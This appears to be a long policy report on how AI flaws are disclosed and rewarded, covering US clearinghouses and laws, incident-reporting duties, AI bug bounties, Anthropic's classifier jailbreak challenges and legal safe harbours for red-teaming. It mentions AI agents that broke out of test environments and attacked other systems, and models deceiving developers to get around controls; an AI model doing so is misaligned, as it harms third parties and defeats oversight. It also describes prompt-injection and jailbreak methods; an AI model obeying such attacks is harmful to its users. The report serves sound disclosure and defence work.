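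The Congressional Research Service found that the order relied on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC did not have enough analysts for a programme of this size. Without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months for review.

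The effect on AI flaws could be worse than a general delay. Suppose, for illustration, that CERT/CC's analysts can assess 200 reports a month and already receive 190, and Gold Eagle adds another 60. After six months the backlog reaches 300, so a new report waits about six weeks if the analysts take them in order. But they may take the most dangerous first. Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called in August for "ruthless prioritization", meaning that organisations should concentrate on the vulnerabilities most likely to affect critical systems. That is sensible for software, but CERT/CC rated the two shared jailbreaks of 2025 as low in severity on their own, so similar reports might never be assessed.

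Gold Eagle could also shorten the queue. Moussouris said a clearinghouse that validated findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would have real value "if it is executed well". Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security company Chainguard, thought validation had become less of a problem because companies had learned to separate real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He saw more value in telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it. The same might apply to AI flaws, since a company that builds products on somebody else's model can do little with the news that a jailbreak exists unless it is also told which permissions to remove.

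Gold Eagle has also had to earn trust. Moussouris argued that researchers and vendors had built decades of trust in CERT/CC and working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury had neither those relationships nor experience of coordinating disclosures. The Treasury's role has some logic, since large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for bugs. Still, Moussouris's criticism supports housing an AI disclosure centre with a coordinator that researchers already know, rather than with a ministry chosen for its interest in the technology.

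Participation is voluntary, which limits the flaws Gold Eagle learns about. Lorenc expected most people to keep reporting to the vendor or maintainer first and to turn to the clearinghouse only when a flaw needed national coordination. An AI disclosure centre would probably be in the same position. This would do no harm if a flaw affected only one chatbot. But if the flaw transferred to other models, the centre would hear of it only if the finder or the developer first notified realised that others were affected.

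### Legal protection with an expiry date

Companies that share information through Gold Eagle rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the act shields organisations from liability for monitoring networks, sharing threat information and deploying defences. It also protects shared information from disclosure and from use in regulatory enforcement, and it lets competitors cooperate on cybersecurity without breaking antitrust law. Rival AI developers would value the antitrust protection if they wanted to share information about a jailbreak that affected all of them.

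It is unclear whether the act covers such a discussion. It defines a security vulnerability as something that could help defeat a security control, and security controls as measures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information systems. An email that makes an assistant forward private invoices clearly qualifies. A prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent may not, because it exposes nobody's data and breaks no system. The developers' lawyers would have to decide whether a safety filter is a security control, and cautious ones might advise against taking part.

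The act is also temporary. In February 2026 Congress extended it to the end of September, and the administration asked for ten more years. Congress instead passed another short extension, and the act is now due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A senior White House official told reporters in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act. Constantin (2026) writes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that without it, lawyers would be able to block threat feeds.

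If the act lapses, contracts between the participants could replace some of its protection, but they would bind only those who sign them, so they could not stop a customer from suing a company over information the company had shared. The executive order does not provide this protection, because it expressly creates no legal rights. It tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and mentions no exception for good-faith research.

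### Bills in Congress

The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced in May of that year, was the most direct attempt to bring AI flaws into the existing system. It would have required NIST to adapt the National Vulnerability Database to AI vulnerabilities, and CISA either to adapt the CVE Program or to develop a separate process. It would also have created a public database of voluntarily reported AI incidents. A House bill that September, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, proposed a similar change to the National Vulnerability Database and asked NIST to study whether incident reporting was necessary. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

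Even if the Senate bill had passed, someone would still have had to decide what counts as an AI vulnerability, which is the hardest question. The CVE Program's own AI Working Group was divided on it in 2025, though a legal deadline might have forced the group to publish an answer sooner. The bill also left CISA to decide whether to adapt CVE or build a separate channel.

The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a June 2026 bill, comes closer to the researchers' proposals because it would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI itself. NIST would be an unusual host because it writes standards and maintains the National Vulnerability Database but does not normally negotiate embargoes among vendors. If the bill passed, NIST would have to learn to do this or hand cases to CERT/CC.

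### Britain and China

British officials have addressed jailbreaks more directly. In 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the government's AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, a blog post that applies lessons from vulnerability disclosure to what it calls safeguard bypasses, techniques that defeat a model's protections. The post supports disclosure and bounty programmes for bypasses if the developer defines the scope clearly and does not replace its own testing with outsiders' reports.

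In the British post, a national cyber agency says publicly that methods from software security can apply to flaws that the CVE Program may well exclude. A developer that wants to start a programme based on these methods can cite the post to a sceptical legal department. But the post is advice to developers and does not create a place to send reports, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on five chatbots still has to contact five companies or find a coordinator. On 15 July 2026, the NCSC, CISA and other agencies issued disclosure guidance that covers software manufacturers and online services in general. Inside Privacy links this guidance to the same push for coordinated disclosure as Gold Eagle.

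China regulates disclosure much more strictly. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a vulnerability in its network product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also forbid sharing details of an unpublished vulnerability with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

The ban on sharing abroad could obstruct coordination if it applied to AI flaws. Suppose a researcher in Shanghai finds a prompt injection that works on both DeepSeek's chatbot and an American one. The researcher could report it to the two developers, but apparently not to CERT/CC, whose job would be to find out who else is affected. The rules predate the spread of chatbots, and it is unclear whether officials would treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability in a network product. They would be more likely to treat a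 prompt injection that exposes private data as one. Because of the two-day deadline, the Chinese state may also learn of an unfixed flaw well before most affected users do, which would give foreign developers a reason to hesitate before sharing their findings with Chinese competitors.

### Duties to report incidents

Some newer laws require AI developers to report incidents rather than vulnerabilities. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. The term includes deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027,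 sets a 72-hour deadline and applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the payments news publication The Paypers.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident is broader than California's. Besides deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, it includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by an AI system can count once it has happened.

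None of these duties replaces voluntary flaw disclosure. In the earlier example, a researcher's technique makes five chatbots explain how to produce a nerve agent. If nobody has used the technique to cause harm, there is normally no incident, and a developer that receives the researcher's report has no duty under these provisions to pass it on. If somebody follows the instructions and people die, the developer must report to a public authority but not to the other four companies, and by then a warning to them would be late. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, which protects sensitive details but keeps other developers from learning from the reports.

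California's law requires the Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report critical safety incidents too. Someone who sees evidence of an incident that a developer hasn't disclosed can therefore report it to the state. The channel is only for incidents, so it isn't meant for untested suspicions or new jailbreaks.

| Scheme | What it receives | From whom | Legal protection | Relation to existing cyber bodies |
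|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA playbook | Cyber incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI | JCDC partners | Existing information-sharing protections | Inside CISA |
| AI-ISAC (planned) | Threat information, probably including flaws in models | Probably member companies | Undecided | Beside the existing ISACs |
| Gold Eagle | Software vulnerabilities found with AI | Anyone, with companies as partners | 2015 act, due to expire on 11 December 2026 | New body under the Treasury that uses CISA's case system |
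| California, New York and EU laws | Serious incidents | Developers, plus the public in California | Reporting is compulsory | Mostly beside them |

The White House may add national rules on incidents. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that its task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. The task force began by telling AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 12 November its members discussed national standards for these reports, and ways for banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes stresses that the members were discussing these ideas and had not adopted them as rules.

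The task force was responding to AI agents that had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Constantin notes that companies often disclosed these cases weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Protection for banks and energy companies would not help those researchers, and a duty on developers would help only once the developers had noticed what their agents were doing.

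## What do AI-specific bug bounties pay for, and what have they found?

Bug bounties, unlike the incident laws, reward people for finding flaws before anyone is harmed. Several companies now offer them for AI flaws that their security programmes exclude. Most of these rewards are for attacks that take control of an AI agent and universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological knowledge. Someone who discovers that a hiring model marks down older applicants would struggle to find a bounty for it.

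### How safety flaws came to earn rewards

Bias was one of the first AI flaws that a company paid outsiders to find. In 2021 Twitter held a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference, with cash prizes for evidence of bias in the software that cropped users' photographs. Later permanent programmes concentrated on other problems.

OpenAI's first bug bounty, in 2023, paid up to $20,000 for security bugs but excluded the behaviour of its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports that OpenAI argued model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they were not separate bugs that engineers could fix directly, and investigating them took extensive specialist research.

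In August 2024 Anthropic invited researchers to attack a safeguard it had not yet released, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that defeats a safeguard across many requests. Anthropic already had an invitation-only scheme that paid for safety problems in released models, according to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) was therefore slightly too sweeping when it reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbots' answers. The new programme partly answered OpenAI's objection, because a universal jailbreak is a fairly distinct thing to look for, even if it isn't easy to fix.

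### OpenAI's safety bounty

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, alongside its existing security bounty (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for reports of problems that could cause real harm but do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The main category is attacks on agents, such as an email that makes an assistant forward a user's invoices to a stranger. The programme also pays for reports of an OpenAI agent performing prohibited actions at scale on OpenAI's own website, or taking another action that could plausibly cause material harm.

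The other two categories are leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including how its models reason, and ways around account controls, such as bans or checks for automated users. Paying for these reports mostly protects OpenAI's own business, although an attacker who can evade bans may go on to harm other people.

Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are minor, such as a model using rude language or repeating information anyone could find with a search engine, but the exclusion also covers serious cases. A researcher whose jailbreak makes ChatGPT explain how to produce a nerve agent cannot count on a payment. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a "discrete" remedy, a criterion close to the reasoning it gave in 2023.

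Staff from both bounties triage the reports and can move them between programmes, so researchers don't have to decide whether a hijacked assistant is a safety or security problem. That decision can affect how much they earn. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give amounts, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum safety reward at $7,500. To qualify for the maximum, a report must describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend ways to mitigate it.

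The security bounty pays much more than the safety bounty. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that since November a critical vulnerability in a core product can earn a base reward of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can still earn up to $100,000, and bonuses for report quality and loyalty can bring the total to $172,000, about 23 times the safety maximum. Few researchers will ever receive that much, so the fairer comparison is probably the $30,000 for an ordinary critical bug, which is four times the safety maximum.

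Some of the gap is defensible, because a bug on ChatGPT's servers might expose millions of conversations at once, while a hijacked agent usually harms only the person using it. But an attacker can send the same malicious email to many people. The gap also gives skilled researchers who can work on either kind of flaw a clear financial reason to choose the servers.

### What "at least half the time" means in practice

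OpenAI requires an attack that hijacks an agent to work at least 50% of the time. Whoever checks the report can only estimate the true success rate, and OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many trials to run. Suppose the checker makes ten attempts and accepts the report if at least five succeed. The table shows how often attacks with different true success rates would pass this test, and how often they would pass if the checker made 100 attempts and required at least 50 successes.

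| True success rate | Passes with 10 attempts | Passes with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | More than 99% |

With ten attempts and a 50% threshold, more than a third of attacks with a true success rate of 40% would earn a reward they don't qualify for, and nearly two-fifths of those with a true rate of exactly 50% would be wrongly denied one. More attempts solve the first problem but not the second, because an attack right on the threshold will always have close to an even chance of passing. Running 100 attempts is practical if software does it, but not if a person has to set up an inbox and read what the agent did each time.

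The finder's own figures also need some caution. A finder whose attack works 40% of the time could run three sets of ten attempts and report only the best set. The chance that at least one set reaches five successes is about 75% (1 − 0.63³ ≈ 0.75). They may do this without meaning to deceive anyone, for instance by treating the first set as practice. Asking for the results of every attempt would help.

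The threshold also excludes some attacks that matter. If an email hijacks an assistant only 5% of the time and a criminal sends it to 10,000 users, about 500 of them lose their data. OpenAI has a reasonable motive for the rule, since engineers find it hard to test a fix for a flaw they can rarely reproduce. But a low success rate protects users only when repeating the attack is difficult or expensive. For attacks that arrive by email, it would make more sense to ask researchers to measure the success rate over enough trials to be reliable, and to base the reward on that rate and the harm.

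### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI does pay for one type of jailbreak, through private programmes. In July 2025, its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made ChatGPT Agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Each attempt had to start from a clean chat, so nobody could prepare the model with an earlier conversation. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would receive $10,000.

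A later round in 2025 covered GPT-5, with the same ten-question format and main prize. OpenAI added the condition that the prompt must not trigger its moderation system. This makes the test more realistic, because a user whose requests are repeatedly flagged may soon lose their account.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions from ten to five, which could make a prize much easier to win. If a prompt has an independent 80% chance of getting each answer, it gets all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11) but all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). OpenAI may have chosen harder questions to compensate, so results from the two rounds are difficult to compare.

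In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the biology bounty a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. That is more than the usual maximum for a critical security bug. OpenAI evidently considers some model behaviour at least as important as software security, but it pays well only for the behaviour it fears most.

The bounties emphasise universal jailbreaks because making a biological weapon would require answers to many questions. A jailbreak that gets all of them past the safeguards would be far more useful to an attacker than one that works for a single question. The drawback is that someone who finds a narrow but serious jailbreak has little chance of a reward, although OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success.

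It is unclear what the biology bounties have found. OpenAI's announcements of the 2026 rounds do not mention a winner from 2025, and confidentiality agreements cover the participants' prompts and findings.

### Anthropic's programme for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic divides its bounties in much the same way. Its security bounty policy, published in May 2026, covers flaws in infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak and runs through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties for others.

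Participants apply for access and receive a set of harmful biological questions. They also get free use of a version of Anthropic's most advanced model with its current safeguards, which matters because a serious attempt can take thousands of messages. Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers from the model, judged by its own criteria and at its sole discretion.

Because the programme focuses on biology, a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a chemical weapon such as a nerve agent does not qualify unless it also works on the biological questions. A truly universal technique probably would work on them, but the finder has to be admitted to the programme to see the questions and prove it. People outside the programme can use a form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, which is also meant for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats.

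| | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | OpenAI Bio Bounty | Anthropic Model Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Universal jailbreaks on biology |
| Proof | For hijacked agents, success at least 50% of the time | One prompt that defeats the whole set of questions | Detailed answers to a set of harmful questions |
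| Maximum reward | $7,500 | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Access | Public | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants |
| Publication | Same rules as OpenAI's security bounty | Confidential | Confidential without Anthropic's permission |

### Google's programme and Mozilla's 0DIN

In October 2025, Google launched a separate reward programme for AI, which pays for attacks that make its AI products take harmful actions or reveal private data. Google asks people to report jailbreaks and other problems with a model's answers through its products' feedback tools instead. OpenAI draws a similar line in its safety bounty. Three large developers therefore broadly agree that an ordinary jailbreak should not earn a public reward.

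Mozilla's 0DIN pays for jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaks of training data. It covers models from many developers and sets rewards by severity and impact. A hobbyist could be paid there for a jailbreak that OpenAI's and Google's public programmes exclude.

0DIN also keeps a catalogue of reported jailbreaks and runs all of them against each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Developers' own bounties rarely produce such comparisons, because each bounty tests that developer's latest safeguards with a different group of people.

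The figure for Fable 5 is less certain than the others. Hall treats 11 as a minimum because Anthropic suspended the model three days after its release, which cut the testing short. The count could also be too high, because Fable 5 passes requests on sensitive topics to Opus 4.8, and Hall doesn't explain whether 0DIN separated the two models' answers. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in showing that old jailbreaks still work, because it sells a scanner based on its catalogue. Even so, the fall from 130 to 11 makes it very probable that Anthropic's safeguards had improved against known techniques.

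### The first classifier bounty: 183 people and no winner

Anthropic has published more results from its bounties than OpenAI has. Its results concern Constitutional Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' prompts and the model's answers and block anything that breaks a written set of rules. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial conversations, both permitted and forbidden, generated from those rules.

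The invitation-only bounty of 2024 tested a prototype that guarded the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. Each received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The bounty offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten, but nobody found one.

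*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) includes grading instructions for deciding whether an answer is detailed enough. Graders compare the response with a list of topics a complete answer should cover, and the response must address a minimum number of them in the correct context. Under this rule, a model that agrees to help but writes only vague generalities has not failed.

This strictness has a good technical justification, because jailbreaks can make a model less competent as well as less cautious. In later tests, Anthropic found that some jailbreaks reduced a model's score on advanced science questions from 74% to as little as 32%. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore receive instructions that don't work. But the score varied widely between techniques, and Anthropic acknowledges that attackers could probably develop jailbreaks that impair the model less.

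The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. A system that refused every question would never be broken in a bounty, so a report that nobody won means little without the refusal rate.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then built a more practical version. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it refused only 0.38 percentage points more than the unguarded model, a difference that could be due to chance. It required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic opened a public demonstration of the system from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons, and added cash prizes two days into the challenge.

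The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model and spent about 3,700 hours on them. Four participants passed all eight levels, all on the sixth or seventh day. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak. Another's technique was borderline, because it required parts of the answer to the last question and substantial changes for some of the other questions. The remaining two answered all eight questions without a universal jailbreak.

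Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000, including extra prizes for the two whose results didn't fit the original categories. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same totals and presents the challenge as proof of the value of outside researchers. HackerOne sells access to such researchers, but the point is fair here because four participants found ways through a system whose earlier version had just withstood thousands of hours of testing.

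The demonstration was easier to attack than a real product in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could watch for people who repeatedly triggered them and update the system.

The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had run again. Anthropic also regraded the attempts of two people who had stopped one question short. These errors were too small to change the overall results, but they could easily decide who wins a prize, so a bounty that relies on automatic grading needs a person to check close cases.

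### What a bounty with no winner shows

The 2024 prototype and the system in the public challenge could have been equally strong, even though nobody broke the prototype. If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, and that rate is the public challenge's one success in 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour bounty would end without a winner about 44% of the time (e^(−3,000/3,700) ≈ 0.44). The bounties also differed in the number of questions, the subject and probably the mix of participants.

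The first result is better evidence against an easy jailbreak. If finding one took 1,000 hours on average, 3,000 hours would pass without a success only about 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). So it is reasonable to think that people like the participants would need more than 1,000 hours on average to find one in the prototype. That is too much work for casual misuse, but an organised group could easily put in several thousand hours over a year.

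The constant rate is a simplification, because participants differ in skill and learn as they go. One exceptional person may quickly find what many others would miss, and learning could explain why all four successes in February came at the end of the week. A bounty is therefore more convincing if it attracts the best attackers, which depends partly on money. In 2024, a single $15,000 prize would have averaged about $5 for each hour the whole group spent. The later increases to $25,000 and then $35,000 should help, though someone with a working universal jailbreak might still get a better offer from a criminal buyer.

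A bounty that nobody wins also doesn't rule out jailbreaks that are not universal. When Anthropic tested the improved classifiers on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, 4.4% of them (about 440) succeeded, compared with 86% for the unguarded model. A participant who extracted nine of the ten answers in 2024 would have failed, though nine might have been enough for a real attacker.

Finally, each result applies to one version of one system. If the developer retrains the model, changes the classifiers or adds a new product that uses them, earlier testing becomes weaker evidence of the system's security. This is the best argument for the continuing programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic now run instead of occasional contests.

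### Later rounds

Anthropic (2025) ran a short, invitation-only bug bounty in May 2025 that offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it ended, participants moved to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's announcement does not include the number of successful jailbreaks in the May round.

Testing changed the design of the next generation of classifiers. Attackers had found two broad families of techniques that worked because the classifiers examined the user's request and the model's answer separately. Anthropic replaced these classifiers with one that examines both together, which cut the number of successful attacks by more than half but increased computation by 50%. It then added a first check that needs little computation, so that only suspicious conversations go to the combined classifier. The final system increases computation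 by about 1% and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. Showing the engineers which part of the design to replace is perhaps the clearest benefit of adversarial testing so far.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system and made 198,000 attempts to break it. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) credit HackerOne with substantial operational support for this work and thank British and American government testers who attacked various versions.

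Anthropic presents the result as one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of any system it has evaluated. Attempts are a poor unit because a tester who sends a thousand variations with no chance of working lowers the rate without making the system any safer. Hours of testing are a somewhat better unit, and they make the result less impressive. If testers found universal jailbreaks at the same hourly rate as in the February 2025 challenge, 1,700 hours would still produce none about 63% of the time. The other evidence of improvement, especially the halving of successful attacks, is more persuasive than the absence of a universal jailbreak.

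### The jailbreak that the bounty wasn't looking for

Fable 5 showed that outsiders may give little weight to a company's bounty results. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic ran an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours before releasing the model on 9 June 2026, and that it produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also set the safeguards conservatively, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

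Three days later the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the suspension.

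Hall, writing for 0DIN, instead blames a jailbreak that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known researcher, had published online. Anthropic dealt with the government directly and wrote two weeks later, so its explanation is probably more reliable. Anthropic also disputed a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic traced some of the researcher's examples to other models and found only publicly available information in the rest.

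The Amazon technique did not contradict the bounty's result, because it was narrow and the bounty had tested whether anyone could defeat the safeguards across the board. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and every one could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming work. The government acted on a much smaller failure than the bounty had tested for, and the two sides had no agreed way to discuss how serious it was.

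Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since begun drafting one. Anthropic published an early version for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with levels from 0 to 4. The level depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack requires and how easily someone could discover the technique. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Staff can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

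Comparing a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have gives the scorer something definite to measure, which avoids the trouble Spring and colleagues had when they scored the gradient-descent flaw with CVSS. The drawback is that a jailbreak's score changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. This would have been serious in December 2021, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score 0 today.

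Going by Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably also score 0 or close to it. Officials might not accept a score from the company whose product they had just restricted, so the scale will be more useful if someone independent applies it. Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, though its announcements do not mention a reward. The programme accepts narrow jailbreaks, including findings like Amazon's, which the earlier bounty for universal jailbreaks did not cover.

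## What would separate rules change for researchers?

Researchers who join an AI bug bounty have the developer's permission to attack its model within a stated scope. Anyone else usually tests a chatbot through an ordinary customer account, under terms that forbid the behaviour the test is meant to produce. A researcher checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent has to ask it, and the developer sees the same request that someone who wanted to make one would send.

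### Testing without permission

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its model. Breaking it also breaks the terms of service, so the developer can close the account or sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined seven AI companies and found that the terms of most of them prohibited common research methods, including jailbreaks. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

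Account bans are the better-documented risk. The team knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They knew of more at Midjourney, which makes an image generator, than at any of the others. Midjourney banned Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, after he reported that its images plagiarised existing work. He opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too, along with the subscription fees.

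The threat of a ban can also affect which models people study. According to the U.S. Copyright Office (2024), *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspensions. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues say that many people prefer to test Meta's Llama models, which they can run on their own computers without risking an account. Others may choose milder topics or share their findings only with close contacts. These observations come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do such research, so the conversations don't show how many people gave up before starting.

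Lawsuits are less likely, but two US laws make them possible. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond what the company authorised, and it also creates criminal offences. How it applies to attacks on AI models is legally complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software.

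In 2024 the Copyright Office refused to exempt research on AI "trustworthiness" from section 1201 because it thought the section probably didn't apply to the researchers, a reason that mostly favours them. Someone who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with valid credentials, and most district courts have held that this does not bypass a login system. Slowing down automated requests to stay under a limit is closer to obeying the limit than evading it. A jailbreak goes through the model's safeguards like any other prompt, without disabling them.

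The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, agreed, except that it thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as circumvention. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that researchers can cite the Office's reasoning if a company threatens them under section 1201. But they have no exemption, and other techniques, such as breaking encryption, may still be illegal.

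The U.S. Copyright Office also found no specific example of research that section 1201 had stopped. It blamed companies' control over access instead, citing Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues' own statement that legal protection does not prevent suspensions. That is a fair reading of the evidence, although people who abandon a project for fear of a lawsuit rarely say so publicly. Midjourney gave researchers some reason for concern when it changed its terms after Southen's first results to warn of "legal action or a permanent ban" for users who try to infringe intellectual property.

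### Why protection for security research may not be enough

Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. As with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a prompt injection that exposes private data clearly fits the definition, but a jailbreak may not. Sending a hiring model invented applications to see whether it marks down older people is probably not security testing.

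According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, existing protections may not cover tests for problems such as inaccuracy, discrimination, toxic language and fake intimate images. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, similarly said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) that the Justice Department's policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

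NTIA suggested that biased or discriminatory output could count as a "security flaw" under the DMCA's existing exemption for security research. The Copyright Office declined to adopt this reading, partly because nobody had petitioned for it. It also noted that the exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's authorisation, so it would be of little use to someone who tests a hosted chatbot without permission.

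Companies' own promises had a similar gap. In 2024 most of their safe harbours covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, but not jailbreaks or hateful output. OpenAI was a partial exception, as it added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its policy after reading a draft of the safe-harbour paper. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a summary by some of the paper's authors, names Cohere as another, because it allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks, though without an explicit legal promise. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection.

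Researchers also can't easily know in advance whether their work will turn up a safety problem or a security flaw. If someone asks a medical chatbot about drug doses to see whether its advice is safe, and one answer contains another patient's records, their safety test has found a security flaw. A policy that protects only security research gives the researcher a reason not to run the test at all.

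### What a company can promise

The 2024 paper proposes two commitments for developers, covering any behaviour their usage policies prohibit. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy, treats their work as authorised under the CFAA and waives any terms that conflict with it. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and restores any suspended by mistake. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

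Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that judgement. A researcher with an embarrassing finding could not put much trust in a promise to protect good-faith research, because the company would decide whether it applied after reading the report.

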